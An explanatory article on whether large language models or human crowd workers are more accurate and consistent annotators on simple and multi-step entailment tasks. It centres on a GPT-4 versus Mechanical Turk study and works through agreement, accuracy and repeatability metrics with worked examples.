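# Large language models and human annotators on simple and complex reasoning: which is more consistent, and why

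## What "consistent", "simple" and "complex" mean in these comparisons

Data annotation is the work of adding labels to raw material. An annotator may mark a product review as positive or negative, grade an essay, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Companies use such labels to train AI systems, and researchers use them to test those systems. For a long time, only people did this work. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, now do much of it from written instructions, and researchers have run experiments to find out whether people or models do it better.

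Most of these experiments use tasks with a short list of permitted answers. In a typical task, entailment, the annotator reads a passage (the premise) and decides whether it supports a statement (the hypothesis). The experimenters then score the answers against an answer key, the set of labels they treat as correct, though some of these may be wrong.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. All ten had struggled to choose among experts, crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), AI, and some mixture of these. Seven said that limits such as money and time kept them from using experts regularly, which explains much of the appeal of using a model. Two said that AI annotators tended to make fewer errors than people, but that the errors were harder to explain. Ten interviews are too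 few to establish an error rate, but this trade-off would make AI and human annotators hard to rank.

*Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to rank models and people, found that GPT-4 beat crowd workers on inferences that take several steps, while people were "more consistent" on inferences that take one. The paper scored answers against an answer key, so "more consistent" there means "right more often". Other researchers use "consistent" to mean agreeing with colleagues, repeating one's own answer, or not contradicting oneself. "Simple" and "complex" vary in meaning almost as much.

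### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure called decoding uses these probabilities to choose one. As *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the simplest procedure is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is sampling, which picks a token at random but favors more probable ones.

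Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 on a yes/no question. Greedy decoding produces "yes" every time. Plain sampling produces "yes" in about seven runs out of ten, and two runs match with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Depending on the decoding method, the same model with the same prompt can therefore look perfectly consistent or only slightly more consistent than a fair coin, for which two tosses match with probability 0.5.

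Users can adjust this with a setting called temperature. In effect, a temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.7 becomes about 0.84; at a temperature of 2, it falls to about 0.60. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, a limit that *Large Language Models* (2026) sets out formally. Two other settings restrict which tokens can be drawn. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total. None of these settings changes what the model has learned, so *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) advises researchers to report them along with the model and the prompt.

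When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it makes hundreds of choices on the way, and an early one can send everything after it down another path. Experimenters who want only a label can avoid the draw altogether. For most of the general-purpose models they tested, Sanyal and colleagues read off the probabilities of the two permitted answers and computed

s = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)),

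counting anything above 0.5 as "support". This makes the label stable, but it also hides how close the call was, since 0.51 and 0.99 come out as the same yes. OpenAI did not expose the probabilities for GPT-4, so there they took the written answer.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of zero wherever they could, but outcomes still varied from run to run because of the computing hardware and its load. They had to keep the providers' default settings for reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps, because those models offer no temperature control.

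### Accuracy, agreement, and two kinds of steadiness

In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly accepted definition of consistency. Some papers didn't define it, and some definitions contradicted each other. To see how much the definition matters, suppose two annotators answer ten yes/no items, then answer the same ten again some weeks later.

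| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y | N | N | Y | N |
| Annotator A, first pass | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | Y |
| Annotator A, second pass | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | Y |
| Annotator B, first pass | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | N | N | Y | N |
| Annotator B, second pass | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | N |

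Accuracy is the share of answers that match the key. A scores 60% in both passes, while B scores 90% and then 80%, an average of 85%. Repeat consistency is how often one annotator gives the same answer when an identical item is repeated. A scores 100% on this measure, and B, who changed three answers, scores 70%. Agreement between annotators is how often different annotators give an item the same label, right or wrong. A and B agree on 50% of items in the first pass and 60% in the second, even though B's accuracy fell. B switched to A's answer on items 3 and 7, which was right for item 3 and wrong for item 7, and switched away from A's correct answer on item 9.

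Accuracy and repeat consistency are different properties, but inconsistency limits accuracy. When somebody gives two different answers to one item, at most one can match the key, so average accuracy over two passes cannot exceed 100% minus half the share of changed answers. B changed 30% of the answers, so B's accuracy could be at most 85%, which is what B scored. Low accuracy does not limit consistency in the same way, because A could get every item wrong and still repeat every answer.

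Variant consistency is how often an annotator's answers stay logically compatible when someone rewords an item, reorders it, or alters a detail that should not matter. For example, A seems to say yes to nearly everything. If the experimenter replaces each statement with its denial and A still says yes, A has claimed that one passage supports both a statement and its opposite. Repeating the original question would not reveal this contradiction. Novikova and colleagues list several such tests from the literature: opposite statements should get opposite answers, swapping two inputs should make no difference where their order is irrelevant, and someone who accepts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z should accept that X implies Z.

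In an early measurement, a model was more accurate than human annotators but less consistent. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, took tasks with two labelled sentences and swapped the order of the sentences while keeping their labels attached, so that the meaning stayed the same. On one large entailment dataset, RoBERTa-large was 90.0% accurate, but only 64.3% of its answers stayed the same after the swap. The human annotators were 77.3% accurate and kept 96.0% of their answers. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, which had trained on only one sentence order, and the human results come from five people with 30 items each. The models were also small by current standards. A model can also be consistent without being able to do the task. Another model had learned to call every pair in a paraphrase task equivalent, so it scored 100% for consistency.

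People also often fail to repeat their own labels. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowd workers label 50 items from each of four tasks, and again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. On the entailment items, the figures were 72.6% and 58.6%. By the ceiling above, someone with a 74.2% repeat rate cannot average more than about 87% accuracy, whichever answer key is used. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary items should give higher numbers. Every worker's repeat rate fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless workers do not explain the result.

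Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two measures together would explain why people disagree, but their own check did not support this. They reasoned that an item is presumably a matter of opinion if workers differ from each other but each sticks to their own answer, and presumably ambiguous or hard if workers also change their own answers. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but they often disagreed with each other, and the resulting groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

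Repeat consistency can also vary within one person's work on one text. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert reader who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions. Months later, the reader divided the myths in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The sequence of functions was similar but started a step earlier or later. Runs by three families of language models started their sequences at the same places each time. The models' readings were therefore more repeatable, but with only one human reader and no correct answer to compare against, one can't say that they were better.

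Researchers seldom measure any of this. In an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 that reported repeat consistency. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees was not sure anyone had ever measured it. Annotation teams mostly report agreement between annotators because it requires no answer key, and a team that already had the right answer for every item would not need annotators. But agreement is evidence about reliability (whether a measurement can be repeated), not validity (whether it is correct), since annotators who misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way can agree on the wrong labels.

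### The formulas

Raw agreement flatters annotators who use one label most of the time, since they will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what the two would reach by guessing at random while keeping their own habitual rates for each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that they disagree more than chance would produce.

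Suppose two annotators label 100 items. They both say "yes" to 85, both say "no" to 5, and split on the other 10, each saying "yes" to five of them. They agree on 90% of the items, and each says "yes" 90% of the time. If they guessed at those rates, they would both say "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both say "no" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If each had said "yes" half the time, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) warns about this effect, known as the "kappa paradox". It makes kappas from datasets with different mixtures of labels hard to compare.

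Fleiss' kappa extends the same idea to any number of annotators, as long as every item has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works with missing labels and with ordered scales, where a small disagreement should count less than a large one.

All three need only a table of labels, and the columns need not be different people. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) treats repeated runs of one prompt, typically 30, as separate annotators and computes Krippendorff's alpha over them. The result looks like a measure of agreement between annotators but measures one model's consistency across runs, so an alpha of 0.9 means little unless the reader knows who or what the raters were.

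Accuracy has its own problem with lopsided labels. If 90% of the items in a test have the answer "yes", an annotator who never says anything else is 90% accurate. Sanyal and colleagues used macro-F1 instead, because the labels in their datasets were uneven. For each label, precision is the share of the annotator's uses of it that were correct, and recall is the share of the items deserving it that the annotator found. Then

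F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all the labels, with each label counting equally however rare it is.

Annotator A said "yes" nine times and was right five times, finding all five items whose correct answer was "yes". For "yes", that is a precision of 5/9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.71. A said "no" once, correctly, but missed the other four items whose correct answer was "no". For "no", that is a precision of 1, a recall of 1/5 and an F1 of 0.33. The two F1 scores average 0.52, which is lower than A's accuracy of 0.60. On the test where 90% of the correct answers are "yes", someone who always says "yes" has an accuracy of 0.90 but an average F1 of 0.47.

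Two more measures apply to repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the working attempt out of a heap of failures. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer service, where every caller needs the right outcome and nobody is sorting the attempts. If a model tries each task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

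pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. For a single task with six successes in eight tries, pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or 0.96, and pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. With k equal to 1, both reduce to the ordinary success rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) reads the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign of solutions that a model can produce but does not produce consistently.

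If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the formulas simplify to pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that these simplified formulas are wrong when attempts share conditions, such as the difficulty of the task. Across the ten items, A is right 60% of the time, so the simplified formula gives a pass^2 of 0.36. A's true pass^2 is 0.60, because A is always right on six items and always wrong on four. A's pass@2 is also 0.60, since further attempts don't change A's results. B has a pass@2 of 1.00 and a pass^2 of 0.70.

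The same reasoning applies to a result from Yao and colleagues. GPT-4o completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. They rightly present this as a sign of fragility. But if every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, pass^8 would have been 0.61 to the eighth power, or about 2%. So much of the failure must have come from particular tasks that the model nearly always got wrong, while it nearly always got others right.

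Rabanser and colleagues measure repeatability without giving credit for correct answers. For each task they take the success rate p over several runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. On the ten items A gets 1.00 and B 0.70, the same as their repeat consistency. With three or more labels the two measures would differ, because an annotator who gave a different wrong label on each run would still count as perfectly consistent under this measure. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, scores on this measure stayed low even as accuracy rose. However, those models were tested on long tasks with web browsers and booking systems, and one-word labels may well be more consistent.

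Running each item once measures only accuracy, not consistency. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many studies of AI agents do this. A few runs per item also give limited evidence. For example, failing four items on both runs does not prove that A would fail them every time.

### What makes an item simple or complex

Sanyal and colleagues distinguish simple from complex inferences by counting steps. A simple inference combines sentences of the premise in one step, for example by substituting one term for another or understanding a "not". A complex inference takes more than one step, which covers arithmetic and combining several facts spread over a passage. They put items that depend on facts missing from the passage into separate categories. Counting steps is a natural approach for logic, but somebody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, and a fluent reader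 may make an inference in one step that a textbook would divide into three.

People often confuse a question's length, or the knowledge it requires, with the reasoning it requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several fields of knowledge, and volume, meaning size. Their example is an exercise with ten easy additions that counts as correct only if every sum is right. It is harder than one addition but requires no more skill at arithmetic. Someone who gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right about 60% of the time.

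In a puzzle adapted from the same paper, all A are B, some B are C, no C is D, and every D is E, and the task is to say what follows about A and E. The correct answer is that nothing follows. The puzzle fits on one line and requires no knowledge of the world, but Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may sit at level 4 on a scale of logical reasoning whose top band starts at 5. The puzzle is simpler than the page of sums if judged by length, but more complex if judged by the reasoning required.

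One can also measure difficulty by how many people get an item right, without analysing the item itself. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define an item's level as −log(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed. With base-10 logarithms, an item that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. A success rate depends on who is tested. No one has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues start from groups such as school pupils and have a language model estimate how everybody else would do. A success rate also doesn't show why an item is hard. An item that 60% of people get right may require ten trivial sums or one awkward inference. Another human measure, common for software tasks, is the time a skilled person needs.

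None of these measures reliably predicts what is hard for a model. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, through item response theory, a method from school testing. They then compared those difficulties with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. The number of steps correlated moderately with difficulty for models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems (0.49), but hardly at all on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems (−0.08).

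Human and model difficulty do overlap, however. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorts 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct, and models are generally more accurate on the puzzles with more correct human judgments. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. The researchers reviewed those puzzles by hand and found no single cause.

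## GPT-4 against crowd workers on one-step and multi-step inference

Sanyal and colleagues compared crowd workers with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, on an entailment task that asked only whether a premise supports a hypothesis. Most entailment datasets have a third answer, because they distinguish statements that the premise contradicts from statements that it leaves open. The researchers merged these two categories into "not support".

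They also wanted premises several sentences long. The best-known datasets mostly have one-sentence premises, which leave little information to combine and let a model succeed through shortcuts. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) recounts that a simple classifier given only the hypotheses reached 67% accuracy on one of these datasets, SNLI, where guessing would have got about a third right.

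### The items

The researchers drew on ten existing datasets in three groups. Three of them, WANLI, FEVER and ANLI, were already entailment datasets. Crowd workers and a language model produced WANLI together, and FEVER pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. ANLI is adversarial. According to *WANLI* (2022), which introduced the dataset of that name, crowd workers wrote ANLI in three rounds, each time trying to make models fail. Some of those models had been trained on the earlier rounds.

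Another five were reading tests: Cosmos QA (everyday stories), SocialIQA (social situations), DREAM (dialogues), BoolQ (yes/no questions that people had typed into Google) and RACE (English exams for schoolchildren). For multiple-choice questions, a program combined the question with each option to make a statement. In one SocialIQA question, Alex tells some campers a scary ghost story, and the annotator chooses whether Skylar will want to run screaming, laugh or cry. "Skylar will want to run screaming next" became a "support" item, and the statements about laughing and crying became "not support" items. Nothing in the story rules out crying, so "support" here means something closer to "is the best option" than to "follows from the text". Sanyal and colleagues concede that such items are debatable.

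In the last two datasets, Entailer (school science) and ECQA (common sense), the premise is an explanation that someone wrote to justify an answer. The researchers included them because they wanted a tool to check the explanations models give for their own answers.

They drew 100 items at random from each dataset, 1,000 in all, and gave the same items to the people and the models.

### The people and the model

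The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned $15 an hour. Four hundred workers first answered ten trial questions, and the researchers kept 100 who got more than 70% right. After ten more questions, they kept only the 35 who got more than 80% right. Three of these workers labeled each item and the majority decided, so the human score reflects small panels of screened workers rather than a typical individual.

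Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.6, which is about normal for this kind of work. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) lists 0.60 for the original annotation of WANLI and 0.68 to 0.72 for ANLI.

Workers chose from five options: the premise supports the claim, partially supports it, contradicts it, partially contradicts it, or is irrelevant. The researchers added the two partial options because some items fitted none of the original three. In the scoring, they counted "support" and "partially support" as "support", and the other three as "not support". According to the instructions, "partially support" was for premises that gave some reason to accept the claim but lacked something needed to be confident of it. A worker could therefore notice that a fact was missing, choose "partially support" as instructed, and be scored as having answered "support".

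GPT-4 received much less guidance than the workers. Its prompt contained the premise, the hypothesis and the question "Given the premise, is the hypothesis correct?", with no definitions or worked examples. It also lacked the workers' instruction to assume that the premise was true even if they disagreed with it. The researchers limited GPT-4's reply to a single token, so it had to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning. In the rare cases when it produced another word, they chose a label at random.

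GPT-4's average score on the complete datasets fell from 0.79 to 0.77 when the researchers added two worked examples from Entailer to the short prompt, and its SocialIQA score fell from 0.69 to 0.62. They suspected that examples from one dataset were a poor guide to the others, but GPT-4 also got worse on Entailer itself, from 0.86 to 0.83.

*Are Machines Better at Slow Thinking?*, an earlier version of the paper presented at a 2024 workshop, described multi-step inference over long passages as "requiring slow thinking". That may be true for people, but GPT-4 had to do all of its work before the first word of its answer, which for a language model is close to the opposite of slow thinking.

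### The scores

All scores are macro-F1. The last column comes from a separate run of GPT-4 on each dataset's full evaluation set, which the workers did not attempt.

| Dataset | Group | People, 100 items | GPT-4, same 100 items | GPT-4, complete dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | Entailment | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| FEVER | Entailment | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ANLI | Entailment | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
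| Cosmos QA | Reading test | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| SocialIQA | Reading test | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| DREAM | Reading test | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| BoolQ | Reading test | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| RACE | Reading test | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Entailer | Explanation | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| ECQA | Explanation | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average | | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

GPT-4 and the people nearly tied on the shared items, averaging 0.75 and 0.73 respectively. The people averaged higher than the other four models. The best of those, Google's Flan-T5-xxl, averaged 0.70, and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.68.

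The gap exceeded 0.10 on four datasets. People led by 0.13 on SocialIQA and 0.11 on Entailer, while GPT-4 led by 0.13 on Cosmos QA and 0.12 on ANLI. GPT-4's lead on ANLI is a little surprising, since crowd workers wrote those items to fool models. However, those models were much weaker than GPT-4, and nobody had checked that the items would be easy for other crowd workers working quickly.

The macro-F1 of 0.48 on ECQA is low for everyone because of how the metric works. "Support" is the correct answer to every ECQA item, so a single answer of "not support" adds a second label with an F1 of zero, which roughly halves the average. A score of 0.48 therefore means an F1 of about 0.96 for "support", or about 92 of the 100 items correct.

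GPT-4's results on the complete datasets make the human leads look less secure. Its score rose from 0.61 on the sample to 0.69 on the complete dataset for SocialIQA, and from 0.80 to 0.86 for Entailer. If the workers' scores had stayed the same, both of their leads would have shrunk to 0.05. But if the 100 sampled items were harder than average, the workers would presumably have done better on the rest too. On RACE, GPT-4's score differed by 0.17 between the sample and the complete dataset, so results from 100 items can be quite misleading.

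The same paper contains evidence that the weakness on SocialIQA is not inherent to language models. Sanyal and colleagues trained Flan-T5-xxl, an openly downloadable model, further on entailment items from ANLI, RACE, ECQA and one additional dataset. In the more successful version, they showed the model a premise with two statements and penalized it unless it scored the better-supported one higher by some margin. This suits reading tests, where a wrong option is often just less plausible than the right one. The trained model scored 0.74 on the complete SocialIQA dataset, which it had not trained on, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.74 for the workers on their sample. Its average across all ten datasets was 0.78, against GPT-4's 0.79.

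### Four types of reasoning

The scores by dataset do not show which kinds of inference caused the gaps. To find out, the researchers had computer science graduate students classify the 400 items from the four datasets with large gaps, two students to an item. The students first decided whether the premise contained everything needed to judge the hypothesis. If it did, they rated the reasoning as easy (the "simple" type) or moderate (the "complex" type). If it did not, they said what kind of information was missing.

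| Type | What the item involves | Share of items | All four datasets together | Within single datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deduction | Combining sentences in one step, with at most a synonym or a "not" to handle | About 25% | People slightly ahead | People well ahead on Entailer, where this type is most common |
| Complex deduction | More than one step, such as arithmetic or joining several facts | About 20% | GPT-4 well ahead | Most common in ANLI and Cosmos QA, where GPT-4 led |
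| Missing general knowledge | A fact that one could look up, or common sense | About 30% | Roughly equal | GPT-4 ahead on ANLI, people ahead on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA |
| Missing local knowledge | A detail about these particular people or events that the premise leaves out | About 25% | Roughly equal, and harder for both | People ahead on SocialIQA, GPT-4 ahead on Cosmos QA |

The paper's headline finding rests on the first two rows, and the evidence is stronger for GPT-4's lead on complex deduction than for the human lead on simple deduction. The human lead was small over the four datasets together and large only in Entailer, so people must have had little or no advantage on the simple items in the other three. In their summary of the scores, Sanyal and colleagues say that both SocialIQA and Entailer require simple deduction, but their students found that missing knowledge was prominent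 in SocialIQA. The human lead there probably owes more to common sense about social life than to deduction, so the claim about simple inference rests mostly on about 100 science items from Entailer.

The types also overlap heavily with the datasets. Simple items came mostly from Entailer, and complex ones mostly from ANLI and Cosmos QA. The researchers had chosen all four datasets because people and GPT-4 differed on them. If people did better on Entailer for an unrelated reason, such as its writing style or how its labels were chosen, the analysis would still have shown people ahead on simple deduction. A cleaner test would compare one-step and two-step items on the same subject from the same source.

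How well people can tell one-step from two-step inference also matters. The students agreed fairly well but far from perfectly (Fleiss' kappa = 0.62). Less specialized annotators do poorly at a similar task. In *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Su, Cardie and Healey (2025) had 40 crowd workers sort questions by whether they needed one fact or several. The workers were right only 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though they had just done four exercises on this difference.

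The claim that people are "more consistent" on simple deduction is based only on these scores. No worker labeled an item twice, and the researchers do not report how often GPT-4 repeated its answers. They tested rewording only on Flan-T5-xxl, whose average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.72 across six versions of the prompt. These similar averages are limited evidence of consistency, because a model can keep the same average while changing its answers to many items.

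### What the items look like

The paper's opening example of a simple inference has a two-part premise: sea air can cause scurvy, and scurvy is a disease. The hypothesis is that scurvy is a disease caused by sea air. This follows in one step, so an annotator who accepts the premise should answer "support". But scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, so an annotator who answers "no" may have failed to join the two parts or may know the real cause. The workers were told to ignore such knowledge, while GPT-4 had to say whether the hypothesis was "correct".

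GPT-4 did miss a similar item. The premise was that an iron oxide can be made from oxygen and rust, and that both are gases at room temperature. The hypothesis was that two elements, both gases at room temperature, can combine to form an iron oxide. The answer key has "support", which the workers chose and GPT-4 did not. But the premise is chemically wrong, since rust is a solid and is itself a form of iron oxide. The hypothesis also assumes that rust is an element, which is not in the premise. Either problem could justify GPT-4's "no", so this item is weak evidence that it could not manage a one-step substitution.

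The workers' errors on complex items are easier to recognize. In one item, a recipe for fried watermelon says to cut the fruit in half and then cut each half in half again, and the hypothesis is that the watermelon should be in six pieces. That makes four pieces, and the recipe mentions "four wedges", but most of the workers answered "support". In another, the premise describes a stadium that hosted football matches and could hold 22,000 people, and the hypothesis is that 22,000 people go to football matches there. But 22,000 is the stadium's capacity, not its attendance, and the premise adds that the stadium closed in 1999. The workers accepted this hypothesis too, while GPT-4 rejected both.

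These errors look more like lapses of attention than limits of reasoning, since almost any adult can work out what halving a watermelon twice gives. Sanyal and colleagues also suggest this explanation, since Mechanical Turk workers earn more by finishing quickly, and rushing would hurt accuracy most on items with several steps. They also suggest that GPT-4 was better at handling long passages.

GPT-4 also missed some complex items that the workers got right according to the answer key. In one, the premises are that freshwater mussels used to live where a mountain range now stands and that freshwater mussels live in fresh water. The hypothesis is that fresh water used to cover the mountain range. The workers agreed with the key's label, "support", while GPT-4 answered no. A strict reader could again side with GPT-4, because the mussels could have lived in a few streams.

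Sanyal and colleagues published twelve such examples, three for each type of reasoning. The correct answer is "support" for three of them. The workers answered "support" to ten, including those three, and GPT-4 answered "support" to two, both incorrectly. The researchers chose these items as illustrations, so the counts are weak evidence about the full data. Still, they suggest that the workers and GPT-4 may have differed in how much evidence they required, and not only in how many steps they could manage. Counting "partially support" as "support" would also shift the human answers toward "support".

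A difference in strictness can't fully explain how GPT-4 and the workers compare. Two in three SocialIQA statements are unsupported, so annotators who accept too many statements should do badly there, but the workers had one of their best results relative to GPT-4 on that dataset.

### Later results on the same datasets

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the experiment did not allow the written reasoning that newer reasoning models depend on. Later studies have tested newer models on some of the ten datasets and new groups of people on others, but none of the studies described here repeated the original comparison.

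ANLI has the longest record of model results. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that smaller models scored about 33% on it, no better than guessing among three answers. On the third and hardest round, GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best specialized system. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six models on five entailment datasets and found that ANLI was still the hardest. None scored above 70% on the third round, including the largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

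Small models still scored poorly on the third round in 2026. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Without worked examples, their macro-F1 ranged from 45.5 to 61.5 out of 100. With the best selection of examples for each model, it ranged from about 50 to 67.

GPT-4's 0.86 on ANLI looks far better than any of these results, but much of the difference may come from the task. Madaan and colleagues and Perez and colleagues kept all three answers, so a model lost credit when it confused a contradiction with an open question. Sanyal and colleagues counted both as "not support", so that error did not lower GPT-4's score, and they used ANLI's whole test set rather than only the hardest round. Madaan and colleagues also tested base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Their results and those for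 the small models therefore do not show that the best models of 2026 would do poorly on ANLI.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compared participants' answers with the official labels on 30 items from each of nine datasets. On SocialIQA, participants matched the label 68% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. They rated each of the three options from 0 to 100 instead of judging one statement at a time, so the result is not directly comparable with the workers' 0.74. But if people disagree with a third of the official answers to questions about ordinary social life, a model's errors on the same questions are hard to interpret.

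In the experiment by Su and colleagues, crowd workers answered questions from 10 to 20 paragraphs of text. They got 84.1% right when the answer needed one fact and 80.2% when it needed several, but each exercise had only about six questions, so the difference could easily be chance. When they had the separate facts in front of them and only needed to combine them, they got 97.3% right. Their most common errors were answering a different question from the one on the page, such as giving a person when the question was about a date, and confusing people with similar names. The 97.3% score suggests that combining facts was not the workers' main problem, which fits the idea that the watermelon and stadium errors came from careless reading.

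Results on other material depend heavily on the model. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and model reasoning, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, ranked at about the 15th percentile of human players. So a model of roughly GPT-4's generation could lose to most people on a demanding reasoning task, even though GPT-4 had beaten crowd workers on short items with two or three steps. Two newer reasoning models outscored the best human player, who scored 1.80. GPT-5 scored 2.10 and OpenAI's o3-pro scored 2.14.

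Newer models may also have stopped doing worse on simple items, though not all at once. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025), GPT-5 got at least 99.5% of deductions right at every depth from 0 to 9, so its accuracy on simple and complex items differed by at most half a percentage point. On a version of the test in non-natural language, Claude Opus 4.1 got fewer than half of the items right at depth 0, the shallowest level.

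## How the human score, the answer key and the metric shape the result

Sanyal and colleagues compared a single answer from GPT-4 with the majority vote of three screened crowd workers. Voting usually raises accuracy. Suppose three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. People would then appear to beat a model that scored 85%, although each person is less accurate than the model.

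Other scoring rules would give the same three people very different scores:

| Rule for counting an item as correct | Human score |
|---|---|
| All three people are right | 51.2% |
| One person, picked at random, is right | 80.0% |
| The majority is right | 89.6% |
| At least one person is right | 99.2% |

Real workers gain less from voting because they tend to misread the same items. If 30% of workers would get an item right, a majority of three gets it right 21.6% of the time, so voting lowers the score on such items. Most of the workers accepted that a watermelon halved twice makes six pieces, and a larger panel would probably have made the same mistake.

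The paper's agreement figures can be used to calculate the most that majority voting could have raised the human score. On Entailer, the school science dataset, pairs of workers gave an item the same label 82% of the time. With two possible labels, three workers either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs matches. The workers must therefore have been unanimous on about 73 of the 100 items and split on 27, since 73 + 27/3 = 82. Voting would have helped most if the majority was right on all 27 split items. One worker in three would then have been wrong on each of those items, so the average worker was at most 27/3 = 9 points less accurate than the majority vote. On SocialIQA, where pairs agreed only 54% of the time, the same calculation allows a difference of up to 23 points.

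These are upper limits. The workers chose from five options, and if the agreement figures count "support" and "partially support" as different answers, there were fewer real disagreements. Still, the vote could account for most of the human lead on Entailer (0.11) and all of it on SocialIQA (0.13).

Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers also applied voting to several other models, sampling 40 written-out answers to each question and taking the most common one. They did not use voting for GPT-4 in the comparison with the workers, though it would not have helped on items that GPT-4 gets wrong every time.

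### A hundred items per dataset

Each dataset contributed only 100 items. A score near 0.8 on 100 random items has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of 0.04 × √2, or about 0.057, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.11. Two equally good annotators who each answered their own 100 items would therefore often differ by several hundredths, and by more than 0.11 in about one case in 20.

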